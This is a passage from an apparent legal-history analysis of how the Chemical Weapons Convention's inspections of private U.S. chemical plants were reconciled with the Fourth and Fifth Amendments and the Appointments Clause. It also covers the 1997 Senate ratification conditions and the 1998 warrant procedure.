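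The final treaty matches some of the study's recommendations, though this doesn't prove that the study influenced it. The treaty limits the number and length of routine inspections at most plants. It also exempts personal passenger vehicles from searches as they leave a site under challenge inspection, which the study had urged because police normally need probable cause to search a private car. But the treaty kept the phrase about records that inspectors "deem relevant." It also kept the requirement that each member pass criminal laws, which the study would have preferred to delete because courts tolerate more intrusive inspections when the results can't be used to imprison anyone.

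### The final timetable and the constitutional clause

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed inspection rules, sets this timetable for a challenge inspection:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice to the host government of the site | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
| Arrival at the perimeter | Within 36 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry |
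| Access inside the perimeter | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry |
| Length of the inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

A host country that receives the minimum notice and uses all the time allowed has five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. In the United States, that gives the government time to ask the owner for consent and, if the owner refuses, to go before a judge.

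Paragraph 41 of Part X requires the host to give the greatest degree of access it can, but allows it to take into account "any constitutional obligations it may have" concerning proprietary rights or searches. The exception is limited to constitutional duties on those two subjects, whereas the American proposal of 1991 referred to "legal obligations", which could have included any statute a government passed.

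A government that relies on the clause must still address the suspicion by other means, and it may not use the clause to hide a violation. If an American owner refused entry and a judge declined to issue a warrant, federal officials could still offer aerial photographs, since photographing an open plant from the air is not a search under *Dow Chemical*. They could also offer shipping records they already had or samples from public land outside the fence, but another government would learn little from this evidence about what was happening inside a closed building.

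The Justice Department told the Senate in 1996 that if the Fourth Amendment blocked a challenge inspection, the United States would remain in full compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rotunda was less confident, noting that only the government, not a private owner, can invoke the treaty's clause on constitutional obligations. He also found the ban on improper use of the clause circular, because inspectors can't know whether a government is invoking its constitution to hide something unless they go in and look.

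This circularity means that a lawful refusal may leave the accusing government as suspicious as before. Rotunda's point about private owners matters less, because owners in the United States don't need paragraph 41. The Fourth Amendment applies in American courts whatever the treaty says.

More importantly, he observes that the clause covers only challenge inspections. If a judge refused a warrant for a routine inspection, the United States would have no comparable excuse.

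### Searches without a warrant

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee considered the constitutional argument in September 1996, as the full Senate prepared to take up the treaty. The subcommittee also considered S. 1732, an implementing bill that Senators Richard Lugar and Claiborne Pell had introduced in May. Much of the disagreement concerned the bill more than the treaty.

Richard Shiffrin, a deputy assistant attorney general speaking for the Justice Department, expected most owners to consent, partly because the chemical manufacturers supported the treaty. If the owner of a declared facility refused, the government would ask for an administrative warrant, whether the inspection was routine or a challenge. For an undeclared site, it might need a criminal search warrant. It would proceed without consent or a warrant only in "exigent circumstances", emergencies too urgent to wait for a judge.

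Shiffrin noted that four major environmental statutes already applied, to varying degrees, to most of the plants that would have to file declarations under the convention. He argued that the plants' owners therefore had a reduced expectation of privacy and that a judge could properly issue a warrant, but he did not claim that inspectors could inspect without one.

The critics objected mostly to warrantless inspection. In testimony excerpted in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that neither the treaty nor S. 1732 required anyone to seek a warrant. He assumed that the drafters had made warrants optional because a judge might refuse one.

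Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, agreed with Yoo that the inspections would probably fail the *Burger* test. He also rejected the test itself, arguing that the Fourth Amendment protects people from searches unless particular facts justify them, and that notice and regular visits are no substitute for such facts. His reading of the text is coherent, but the Supreme Court had rejected it for administrative inspections in *Camara* almost thirty years earlier.

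Rotunda argued from *Barlow's* that if the Court would not let safety inspectors into workplaces without a warrant, it would hardly allow a more thorough search that could extend to someone's garage. The comparison is sound for an inspection without consent or a warrant. But the government had already said it would get one or the other except in emergencies, and Rotunda's footnotes mention a 1997 bill that provided for search warrants.

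Rotunda made a more original argument based on *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to take a drug test. The Court did so partly because the law was a poor way to catch drug users, since candidates could choose the test date and abstain beforehand. Rotunda thought the Chemical Weapons Convention had the same defect. Inspectors could search trucks leaving a site but not the trunks of private cars, where someone could easily hide a small quantity of a lethal chemical.

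This puts the drafters in an awkward position, because the 1991 study had recommended exempting cars on Fourth Amendment grounds. If narrowing a search makes it less effective, and ineffectiveness makes it unreasonable, almost any compromise becomes suspect. *Chandler* also concerned a search without a warrant or individual suspicion, so it is less relevant to an inspection that a judge has approved.

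The Justice Department's case was weakest on challenge inspections of declared facilities. To get an administrative warrant under the bill, the government would have had to swear that the treaty was in force, that the site was subject to this kind of inspection, that everyone had followed the procedures and that the inspection would be reasonable. None of those statements gives a judge any reason to think that the other country's accusation is true, and there is no neutral plan to rely on instead. Stockton had found that when an administrative inspection responds to a particular event, courts may want some plausible basis for expecting a violation.

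Congress could resolve most of the warrant objection by requiring a warrant whenever an owner refused inspection and letting the judge deny it. But no statute can authorize a search for evidence of crime at an undeclared warehouse if the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause and the government doesn't have it. The inspection then can't go forward, and the United States has to rely on paragraph 41 to avoid a breach.

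Pilon saw this as the treaty's central flaw. If American judges could stop inspections, other countries could claim equivalent protections, and the verification system would lose its value to the United States. Rotunda made a similar prediction. They were right about the incentive, since any member can invoke the clause. But other members would still have to grant the greatest access their constitutions allowed and address the suspicion, and a police state would have trouble identifying a constitutional right that prevented the search.

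A sharper dispute arose over the 1991 study's recommendation that Congress forbid injunctions, which are court orders that would halt an inspection, and let owners sue the government for damages afterwards. The study cited the law that generally bars courts from stopping the collection of a federal tax. Tanzman and Barry Kellman, a law professor who also co-wrote the study, repeated the idea in a 1994 paper. Pilon objected that this treated the right against unreasonable searches as if it were only a right to compensation, and asked whether Tanzman would let Congress restrict speech on the same terms. Rotunda expected courts to strike down the ban on injunctions.

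The study's claim that Congress may sometimes postpone a remedy was better supported than its critics acknowledged, but postponing a remedy doesn't make the search lawful. An owner who wins damages has proved that the government violated the Constitution, and the next owner listed for inspection will know about that violation.

### Foreign inspectors and the Appointments Clause

Yoo thought appointments posed a deeper problem than warrants. Under Article II of the Constitution, the President nominates principal officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, while Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone appointed to exercise "significant authority" under federal law is an officer and must be appointed in one of these ways. The rule keeps any one branch from controlling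 appointments and lets voters hold somebody responsible for them.

Yoo argued that OPCW inspectors fit this description. He reasoned that their authority inside an American factory must be federal, because only federal law would give them the right to enter. They would decide what to examine, question employees and run tests, and their findings could lead to criminal penalties. Courts and attorneys general had classed tax inspectors and army chaplains as officers, and Yoo reasoned that if a chaplain was an officer, so was a person who could search a chemical plant.

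The Technical Secretariat also chooses which plants to visit. Yoo compared this to doing the jobs of both the police, who select a target, and a judge, who approves the search. Americans could vote out the politicians who supervised an abusive prosecutor, but their only recourse against an abusive Secretariat would be to leave the treaty.

He proposed a remedy for each half of the problem. American officials could conduct the search themselves, handling the samples and documents while the foreign inspectors watched and advised. Or the President or the Secretary of Commerce could appoint the inspectors as American officers, since the Constitution does not require officers to be citizens. An inspector who also worked for a foreign government would then need permission from Congress, because the Constitution forbids federal officers to hold a foreign office without it. As for choosing the sites,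 Congress could require a warrant from a federal judge or, if it decided that warrants were unnecessary, have the Secretary of Commerce review each request. In either case, the judge or the Secretary needed real power to refuse the request.

Pilon praised this analysis and went further, arguing that the people had never given Congress any power to hand over to foreign officials. Adams was more hopeful and thought a compulsory warrant from a neutral magistrate might answer much of the appointments objection as well as the search objection.

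The Justice Department's statement covered the Fourth Amendment but not Yoo's theory. The best reply to that theory is probably that inspectors hold no American office. They work for and report to an international organization, whereas the people in the cases Yoo relied on all worked inside American institutions. Inspectors can't fine an owner, arrest anyone or force their way in. If an owner resists, only American officials and courts can compel entry. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court repeated an old requirement that an officer hold a continuing position established by law, a description that is hard to apply to a foreign chemist who spends four days at a plant in Texas.

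That reply is compatible with the view of Koplow and the 1991 study that inspectors are subject to the same Fourth Amendment limits as American officials. A private person who searches a house at the request of the police is also bound by the Fourth Amendment, but does not become a federal officer by doing so.

Yoo's complaint about site selection is weaker where he objects to the Secretariat picking some plants at random, without any suspicion. Random selection is the kind of neutral method that satisfies *Barlow's*.

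After ratification, Yoo kept the main argument but presented it more cautiously in *The new sovereignty and the old constitution*. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court had arguably stretched the law several times to uphold international agreements. He also wrote that ambiguities in the Court's appointments cases might offer ways to reconcile the treaty with the Constitution.

A statute could meet most of the appointments objection, even as Yoo states it, by putting one American official in charge of the search and giving another the power to refuse it. But it could not make the Secretariat accountable to American voters. Anyone who considers that essential, as Pilon seems to, will object to any treaty that lets an international body choose the sites.

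### Trade secrets and the Fifth Amendment

The last objection was that inspections could reveal trade secrets and so violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A chemical company's most valuable property at a plant may be a temperature setting or the order in which workers combine the ingredients, and an experienced inspector could learn either during a visit.

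In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government can destroy a secret's value by revealing it. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data so that it could sell its pesticides. It sued after 1978 amendments to the pesticide law let the agency use one company's data in judging a competitor's application and disclose some of the data to the public.

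The EPA's duty to pay Monsanto depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so the EPA might owe compensation if it broke that guarantee. Disclosing data submitted before or after that period was not a taking, because the law gave no such guarantee before 1972 and Monsanto knew the new rules when it applied after 1978. Even where Monsanto had a claim, it could seek payment but could not stop the program.

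The 1991 study concluded from this that Congress could reduce the number of claims by warning companies in advance that inspectors might see their secrets, and could set up a simple process for paying the claims that remained. The pesticide law offered a model because it let companies mark their secrets and provided for binding arbitration over their value.

The first lesson applies only partly to CWC inspections. Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in exchange for its data. A company facing a CWC inspection may have run the same plant for decades and gets no new license in return. The owner of an undeclared site has made no exchange with the government, so a warning in a statute would do little to defeat its claim.

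Rotunda accepted that the takings objection, unlike the search objection, could be met with money, but he was concerned that nobody had arranged to pay. The treaty requires the OPCW to take every precaution with confidential information, but has no scheme for compensating a company that loses it. It also lets a government withhold only information unrelated to the treaty. Because so many chemicals have both civilian and military uses, Rotunda thought almost any information worth stealing from a chemical plant would count as related. This underestimates managed access, which often lets a company show that a reactor isn't making nerve agent without revealing the recipe for what it does make.

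Rotunda also argued that the inspectors' right of entry was itself a taking, however little they learned. He relied on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court required compensation for a cable company's small installation on an apartment building. But that installation was permanent, while inspectors leave after a few days. The Court later came closer to his view in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), when it held that a California rule giving union organizers recurring access to farms was a taking. But it added that a government search consistent with the Fourth Amendment and state law is not a taking. If an inspection satisfies the Fourth Amendment, this part of the takings claim probably fails.

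If a foreign competitor started using a company's process two years after an inspection, the company would have to prove that an inspector had passed it on, which would be difficult if the inspector lived abroad and ignored an American subpoena. The draft that Stockton examined protected both the organization and its inspectors from liability for leaks, and the study left open whether the ordinary law on claims against the United States covered theft by someone the government did not employ. Rotunda wanted the government to bear the cost when an inspector refused to testify, since it had let the inspector into the plant and then out of the country. Congress could decide by statute who bore the cost, and the 1998 Act included a remedy for lost trade secrets.

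## 1996 and 1997: the Senate fight over ratification

The full Senate was due to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in September 1996, the same month as the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on searches. The Clinton administration pulled the treaty on the very day that senators were supposed to vote.

### Why the 1996 vote did not happen

The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations had recommended consent, subject to 7 conditions and 11 declarations, in a report dated September 11. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the committee, had to file that report even though he opposed the treaty and had lost the committee vote by 13 to 5.

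When the treaty came back to the floor the next spring, Helms told the Senate that the White House had pulled it because it did not have the necessary 67 votes (Congressional Record, April 23, 1997). Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who made much of the detailed case against the treaty, gave the same account. Both men opposed the treaty, but their explanation is believable, since an administration that expected to win would have had little reason to stop the vote.

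Bob Dole was part of the reason for the missing votes. He had left the Senate that summer to run for President against Bill Clinton, and Trent Lott, his successor as majority leader, asked for his view of the treaty. Dole later said he had raised concerns and hoped for a treaty that was "effectively verifiable and genuinely global", but Kyl remembered the answer as a letter in opposition. Kyl also corrected a television report that Dole had asked for the withdrawal, which was the administration's own decision. Still, with the election less than two months away, Republican senators would have found it awkward to approve a treaty Clinton wanted when their nominee had just criticized it.

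Inspection of private firms was one of several objections to the treaty in 1996, and probably not the one that stopped the vote. Neither of the two concerns Dole named was about foreign inspectors in American plants. Helms complained of a "crushing effect on business", but he listed it after the treaty's limited membership and the difficulty of verifying it.

### How Helms and Biden agreed on 28 conditions

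After Clinton won the election, the treaty's supporters had a deadline, because the CWC would enter into force on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States. Members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with nonmembers three years after that date, and might restrict trade in Schedule 3 chemicals after five. American negotiators had assumed the United States would be a member when they pushed for those penalties.

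Supporters also needed Helms, whose committee again had charge of the treaty. According to Joseph Biden of Delaware, the committee's senior Democrat, the bargaining had two phases. The administration first negotiated with a group of Republican senators whom Lott had appointed. Biden and Helms then met with their staffs for more than 40 hours. Biden asked the opponents to list every objection, and they listed 33. The two sides agreed on conditions to deal with 28 of them.

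Kyl gave a less charitable account. He said that in 1996 the administration had insisted that the Senate accept the committee's resolution unchanged, and that it began to make concessions only after it found that it lacked the votes. The two accounts are broadly compatible. A minority of senators used the bargaining power that the two-thirds rule gave them.

An appendix to the committee's April 1997 hearings lists 23 conditions from an earlier stage of the negotiations, with notes explaining each one. Five of the final 28 conditions are missing. Two of these concern the American contribution to the OPCW's budget and the use of tear gas by American troops. The other three concern inspections: search warrants, the analysis of samples, and confidential business information. This suggests that the negotiators settled the main protections for inspected companies late. Helms told the Senate that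 he would never have let the treaty reach the floor without the concession on tear gas, but he made no such claim about warrants. American forces wanted to be able to use tear gas when rescuing downed pilots.

The Senate took up Helms's resolution, Senate Executive Resolution 75, on April 23 with all 33 conditions attached. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate first rejected the complete resolution by voice vote that afternoon, then reconsidered and approved the 28 agreed conditions as a block, also by voice. Kyl and several other Republicans asked the clerk to record that they had voted for both. Kyl said he wanted to show that he favored the treaty as long as it had certain protections.

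The five disputed conditions stayed in the resolution unless a majority voted to strike them, and the debate rules did not let supporters offer milder versions. Supporters therefore had to win five votes by a simple majority and then a sixth, on the resolution itself, by two-thirds. Some senators who had voted to keep the conditions might then vote against the resolution. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, said he supported the treaty with all 33 conditions but would reconsider if the Senate removed any of the important ones.

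Opponents could also point to an alternative without foreign inspectors. A week earlier, the Senate had passed S. 495, Kyl's bill to make possession of chemical weapons a federal crime and require sanctions on countries that used them. Biden thought the criminal provisions were necessary in any case, but he noted that an American law could not bind other countries.

### What senators said about inspectors in American plants

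Helms warned that inspectors from China and Iran would enter American businesses whenever they liked, go through confidential documents, question employees, and take secrets and chemical samples, all without the warrant an American police officer would need.

Much of this was wrong. The treaty requires notice to plants, limits the frequency and length of inspections, and lets the host government shield sensitive equipment. The criticism about warrants had been fair, since neither the treaty nor the 1996 implementing bill required them. But by the time he spoke, Helms had agreed to a condition requiring warrants, and the Senate approved it a few hours later.

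Kyl's objection was more careful, because he took the warrant condition into account. He argued in the Congressional Record that the condition would lead to one of two bad results. An international body might decide that the treaty did not allow a member to insist on warrants, which would put the United States in breach. Or it might decide that the treaty did allow this, in which case Iran, China and Cuba would raise constitutional objections of their own. Pilon and Rotunda had also made the second argument.

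The first half of Kyl's dilemma holds only for routine inspections, which he did not distinguish from challenge inspections. The treaty's constitutional clause could excuse a judge's refusal of a warrant for a challenge inspection but not for a routine one. Even for routine inspections, the practical risk was small, because a judge has little reason to refuse an administrative warrant for a plant on a published list.

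#### Espionage and the problem of verification

Helms and Grams expected hostile governments to use inspections to steal commercial secrets. Biden mocked the idea, imagining inspectors searching the files of DuPont, the chemical company based in his state, and going home to Iraq to make nylon, or Corfam, a synthetic leather that he said nobody used anymore. He also claimed that the treaty's rules would prevent any theft of trade secrets. No set of rules could do that, and one of the conditions he had just negotiated was written in case of a leak.

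The opponents complained that inspectors would see too much in the United States and too little abroad. Richard Lugar of Indiana, the treaty's leading Republican supporter, asked of the inspections, "How can it be both too tough and not tough enough?" Biden observed that the more a treaty protects company secrets, the less it allows inspectors to verify.

Inspections can be both too intrusive and too weak, because an honest company that opens its doors may expose a valuable process, while a government with a hidden weapons program can move the evidence before the team arrives. Kyl read out a 1993 American intelligence estimate that a determined country could defeat challenge inspections by using the delays and managed access that the treaty allows. That same managed access protected DuPont. Lugar showed that the critics were inconsistent, but not that the treaty struck the right balance between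 the two dangers.

The two sides also disagreed about what the United States would get in return for opening its plants. Biden quoted George Tenet, the acting director of the Central Intelligence Agency, who had testified that without the treaty's tools it would be much harder to keep policymakers informed about chemical weapons programs abroad. Kyl, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, replied that the United States would learn nothing from a challenge inspection it had requested, since no American could serve on the team and the team's findings would be secret. He was mistaken about the findings, because Article IX of the treaty requires the OPCW's Director-General to send the final report to the requesting government and all other members. The requesting government may also send an observer if the inspected country agrees.

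#### Cost and the number of companies

Kyl put the cost to the federal government at $150 million to $200 million a year. He said a company would pay $50,000 to $70,000 to fill out the forms, and $200,000 to $500,000 if inspectors came. He gave no source for these figures. Opponents talked so much about small business because $50,000 in paperwork is a minor expense for DuPont but a serious one for a firm with thirty employees.

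The two sides disagreed about how many businesses the treaty would affect. Opponents spoke of about 8,000 companies, and supporters of about 2,000 facilities. The different units don't explain the gap, because every affected company must have at least one facility, so about 2,000 facilities could belong to at most about 2,000 companies. The two sides must therefore have disagreed about which kinds of business the treaty covered. Biden, for example, denied that the treaty would open soap manufacturers to inspection.

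At Kyl's price per form, the paperwork would cost American businesses $400 million to $560 million by the opponents' count and $100 million to $140 million by the supporters' count.

Both counts measured who would have to report, and far fewer plants would be inspected. Even at the top of Kyl's range, the 20 inspections a year that the treaty allows at Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites would cost American companies a total of $10 million. Inspections of Schedule 1 and 2 plants would add to that, but most of these plants belonged to firms that had known about the treaty for years.

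The large chemical manufacturers endorsed the treaty, which made it hard to argue that inspections would ruin them. They also had an interest in avoiding the trade restrictions on nonmembers. Biden said these restrictions would cost the industry at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports, while Kyl said they would affect less than 1 percent of the trade.

### The conditions that bear on inspection

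Kyl said nearly all of the 28 conditions restated the Constitution or existing policy, required reports, or required certifications that the President could have signed that day. He thought only two had some meaning, those on tear gas and searches. His view of those two is useful evidence because he had strong reason to belittle all 28.

#### Warrants

Condition 28, in the resolution that the U.S. Senate (1997) adopted, required the President to certify two things before completing ratification. Both apply only when the owner has refused consent:

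- For any challenge inspection, the National Authority (the State Department) will first obtain a criminal search warrant. The warrant must rest on probable cause and describe the place to be searched and the persons or things to be seized.
- For a routine inspection of a declared facility, the National Authority will first obtain an administrative warrant from a federal magistrate judge.

Condition 28 was stricter than the Justice Department's 1996 proposal. Shiffrin had planned to use administrative warrants for challenge inspections of declared facilities, and he had reserved the right to proceed without a warrant in an emergency. Condition 28 requires a criminal warrant for every contested challenge inspection, with no exception for emergencies. The Supreme Court might have allowed inspectors to enter some plants without a warrant on the ground that the chemical industry was closely regulated,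 but the condition made that argument irrelevant.

The warrant requirement made challenge inspections less useful. An accusing government now had to supply enough evidence to persuade an American judge that someone had probably committed a crime at the site. If it had only a suspicious pattern of chemical purchases, or an intelligence source that it would not reveal, an owner who refused could expect to keep the inspectors out. A warrant must also describe the things to be seized, but inspectors often don't know what they are looking for until they compare the plant with its records.

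Condition 28 also gave owners limited protection, because a certification is a promise to Congress about what officials will do. To enforce that promise in court, a company would still need to rely on the Fourth Amendment or a statute, and in April 1997 no such statute existed.

#### Trade secrets and samples

Condition 16 puts financial pressure on the OPCW to deal with leaks. It applies if the President finds persuasive information that an OPCW employee willfully disclosed an American company's confidential business information and that the company lost money as a result. The President must notify Congress within 30 days. The Director-General then has 270 days from that notice to waive the employee's immunity so that the company can sue. If the Director-General does not, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget until the Director-General waives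 immunity or the President certifies that the company is satisfied with some other settlement.

Another condition capped the regular American contribution at $25 million a year, so the most the United States could withhold under condition 16 was about $12.5 million, a serious threat to a young organization. But condition 16 doesn't pay the company anything, and it doesn't make it easier to prove that a particular inspector was the source of the leak, a difficulty Rotunda had raised. It also applies only to willful disclosure, so it doesn't cover carelessness. Kyl complained that nobody had yet arranged for the government to pay firms that lost property through an inspection, and the 28 conditions left that problem for later legislation.

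Condition 18 required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Biden presented it as a protection against espionage, and it is a strong one. A chemist with a sample and good instruments may be able to learn much about how a company makes its product, and the company cannot observe work done in a laboratory abroad.

It is also the condition hardest to reconcile with the treaty. The OPCW's text lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories that the organization has approved, and makes the Director-General responsible for choosing them. Condition 18 limits that choice to American laboratories for samples taken in the United States. Kyl's worry about imitation applies more strongly here than to warrants. Any government can announce that its samples must stay in the country without needing a constitutional right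 to justify it, and the United States would be badly placed to object.

#### The weaker conditions

Condition 12 declared that nothing in the treaty requires or authorizes any action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". This did not change domestic law, since *Reid v. Covert* had already established that a treaty can't override the Constitution. The quoted phrase was directed at other governments, which might otherwise dispute American courts' rulings on what the Fourth Amendment allows.

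In Condition 21, the Senate expressed the view that the On-Site Inspection Agency should be able to help any inspected facility whose owner agreed. The agency, the Pentagon office that had escorted Soviet inspectors at Magna, knew how to prepare a plant for foreign visitors, but its charter confined it to military sites and defense contractors. The condition was only an opinion, and according to the notes in the hearing appendix, the agency would need new legislation. The Armed Services Committee, according to the same notes, would support the idea if companies paid for the help, but might object if the money came out of the defense budget.

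Biden also mentioned condition 9 as a protection for industry, but overstated its scope. He described it as an annual certification that the treaty was not significantly harming legitimate business. The text covers only harm from the limits on making and obtaining Schedule 1 chemicals, so a President could certify this every year without considering what inspections cost anyone.

### The five conditions the Senate struck

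The remaining conditions came to a vote on April 24, and the Senate struck all of them.

| Condition | What it would have required |
|---|---|
| 29 | No completed ratification until Russia had ratified and shown progress on its earlier promises to destroy chemical weapons |
| 30 | No completed ratification until hostile countries that Washington suspected of having chemical weapons had also joined |
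| 31 | A standing refusal to accept inspectors from certain countries, such as Iran and China |
| 32 | Removal of parts of the treaty that promote trade in chemicals and the sharing of defensive equipment |
| 33 | A certification that American intelligence could detect significant violations with high confidence and within a year |

Biden called all five "killer" conditions, and the description was fair for four of them. Conditions 29 and 30 would have let foreign governments decide when the United States could join. Condition 32 would have required renegotiating the treaty with every other member. Condition 33 set a standard that nobody expected the intelligence agencies to meet. Kyl defined a significant violation as one ton of chemical weapons, and one of the 28 conditions both sides had accepted already referred to the agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance.

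The United States could, however, have carried out the condition on inspectors. The treaty already lets a government reject individual inspectors from the OPCW's list in advance. Condition 31 would have required the United States to reject all inspectors of certain nationalities. Grams argued that inspectors from a state that sponsored terrorism would obviously be looking for classified or commercial secrets. The usual answer was that other governments would retaliate by refusing American inspectors. Kyl said he was willing to accept that.

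Excluding American inspectors would have weakened foreign inspections. They were among the people best able to recognize a weapons program in a foreign plant, and the countries most likely to exclude them were the ones the United States most wanted inspected. But the argument over condition 31 was less one-sided than Biden's label implied. The vote to strike it was the closest of the five, at 56 to 44, while at least 66 senators voted to strike each of the others. The President kept his power to reject inspectors one at a time, so American companies still had some protection from the inspectors they feared most.

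Discussing condition 29, Grams doubted that Russia would follow the United States in ratifying the CWC, because Russia had not ratified START II, a nuclear arms treaty, more than 15 months after the United States did. Russia ratified the CWC in November 1997.

### The final vote and Clinton's certifications

The Senate then consented to the treaty by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted in favor, so supporters needed 22 of the 55 Republicans and got 29. At least 18 senators who had wanted to bar certain inspectors voted for the treaty without that protection.

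It is hard to say how many of those votes the warrant condition won. Dole endorsed the treaty at the White House on April 23, saying that the 28 conditions dealt with major concerns and made the difference for him, but he did not single out warrants. John McCain of Arizona, who had taken part in the negotiations, told the Senate that both parties would respect Dole's opinion. Grams, still undecided, listed six matters he cared about, including the nationality of inspectors but not search warrants.

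The last concession did not concern warrants. On the day of the vote, Clinton wrote to Lott and promised to consider withdrawing from the treaty if other members used its trade provisions to spread chemical weapons, and Lott then voted yes. The warrant condition probably mattered more because it let Biden answer the Fourth Amendment objection. Officials would get a warrant whenever an owner refused, so a senator could no longer easily justify voting against the treaty on that ground alone.

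Clinton sent Congress the required certifications on April 25, and the United States completed its ratification the same day. He certified both parts of condition 28 and promised that no American sample would go to a laboratory abroad. He also said he would carry out the Senate's conditions without giving up any of his constitutional authority over diplomacy and treaty implementation, because a condition could not change how the Constitution divides power between the President and the Senate.

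That reservation made little difference for warrants, because the Fourth Amendment would limit an unwanted search of a private plant regardless of what the President and the Senate had agreed. The promise about samples had no such constitutional support, and in April 1997 it depended on the Senate's condition and the President's willingness to honor it.

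## 1998: the warrant procedure Congress enacted

A company could not go to court to enforce Clinton's certification on warrants, but the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* gave owners a statute to rely on. Sections 304 to 306, now 22 U.S.C. §§ 6724–6726, set out how inspectors get into a private plant.

*Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) analyzed an earlier draft of the bill, from April 1997, that was much harder on owners. It would have let officials obtain a warrant for a challenge inspection without probable cause to suspect a crime, barred courts from issuing injunctions against an inspection, and allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for each day that an owner kept a challenge team out. The enacted section on warrants has no ban on injunctions and lets an owner withhold consent "for any reason or no reason".

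### From notice to entry

The National Authority must first give written notice to the owner and to whoever is in charge of the premises. For a routine inspection, it must do so within six hours of hearing from the Technical Secretariat, or as soon as possible after that. For a challenge inspection, it may choose any appropriate time. If officials can't reach anyone in charge, they may post the notice at the site.

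Under the U.S. Code, the notice must give the type of inspection, the basis for choosing the site, the start time and the period covered, and the inspectors' names and titles. In a challenge inspection, it must also include the "appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accusing government supplied. Justice White complained in *Camara* that an occupant facing an inspector without a warrant can't tell whether the law requires the inspection. The notice addresses part of that complaint before the inspectors arrive.

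The government must then ask for consent, and if the owner, operator or agent in charge agrees, it needs no warrant. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, hosts inspections of private plants. Its rules, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, give a company four hours to answer. The company can't consent to only part of an inspection. Its consent covers staff interviews and any area, item or record the inspectors need for their purpose, and excludes only technology under arms export controls. If the company thinks a request is excessive, the leader of the American escort team decides whether it is reasonable.

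If the company refuses or lets the four hours pass, officials may apply to a federal district judge or magistrate judge for a warrant. The proceeding is *ex parte* unless the government requests otherwise, so the owner normally cannot argue against the warrant before the judge decides. Warrants are usually issued this way, and the Supreme Court had approved the practice for safety inspections in *Barlow's*. The Commerce Department seeks administrative warrants itself, but for a challenge inspection it helps the Justice Department seek a criminal search warrant.

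The team can enter with consent or a warrant. Its leader and the federal employees with it must show their credentials, and they must inspect at reasonable times and in a reasonable manner.

### The right to refuse and the offense of impeding

Section 6726 makes it unlawful to willfully turn inspectors away, or to obstruct or slow their work, if the inspection is one "authorized by this chapter". An owner can still withhold consent without violating this provision, because the U.S. Code then allows the inspection only after a judge has issued a warrant. Once officials arrive with a warrant, an owner who keeps them out is refusing an authorized inspection.

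A court would be unlikely to read "authorized" to mean only that the National Authority has approved the inspection, as it must for every CWC inspection. That reading would make it illegal for a company to do what the preceding section permits, and would let the government punish people for insisting on a warrant, which *Camara* forbids. The 1997 bill was more open to this objection because it penalized anyone who refused an inspection required by the Act or by the treaty, and the treaty requires access whether or not a judge has approved it. Congress changed that wording and added "willfully".

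The Act doesn't cover an owner who consents and then changes his mind partway through an inspection. A person can usually withdraw consent to a search, so the safest course for officials would be to stop and apply for a warrant. Section 6726 seems to be meant for a different case, in which a manager keeps agreeing to the inspection while his staff lock doors and mislay records.

### What the government must swear for a routine inspection

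Congress turned the *Barlow's* requirements (legal authority, a neutral plan, and proof that officials followed it) into eight statements, which an official must support in a sworn affidavit.

| | What the affidavit must show | How it meets the administrative warrant standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | The CWC is in force for the United States | Gives the inspection a legal basis |
| B | The site must report data under the Act and is subject to routine inspection | Places the site in a class that the law defined in advance |
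| C | The purpose is one of those listed for that group of chemicals, such as checking a declaration | Shows a regulatory purpose, so officials need no evidence of a crime |
| D | The items, documents and areas to be searched and seized | Limits the scope and tells the owner what inspectors may examine |
| E | For Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, no more than one earlier routine inspection that calendar year; for the last two groups, a national total no higher than 20 | Prevents repeated visits to one company and caps the whole program |
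| F | The Technical Secretariat chose the site by the CWC's procedures, which for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites means a weighted random draw | Supplies the neutral plan and shows that it produced this choice |
| G | The earliest start and latest finish | Limits the inspectors' discretion over timing |
| H | A duration within the treaty's limits, unless the owner agrees to more | Keeps the intrusion short |

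The warrant must repeat all eight, and it must name the inspectors, any observers and the accompanying American officials if their identities are known.

Two escort rules bear on item C. No employee of the Environmental Protection Agency or OSHA may accompany the inspectors, so those agencies can't use a treaty visit to look for pollution or safety violations. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors on every visit to a private plant. A company might object that the agent's presence makes the visit a criminal investigation, but the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Burger*.

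Item F is the hardest for an American official to swear to, because the draw takes place in The Hague and the official can only repeat what the Technical Secretariat has told the U.S. government. The U.S. Code therefore requires the government to give the judge all appropriate information it received about the basis for selection, along with anything else it has that bears on whether the choice was reasonable.

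The judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the affidavit shows all eight items. This resembles the rubber stamp that Justice Clark complained about in his *Camara* dissent, in that it leaves little room for a judge who simply dislikes the treaty. But the affidavit has to *show* the facts, so a judge who finds that an official has asserted item F without any support can refuse.

### A Schedule 3 plant refuses consent

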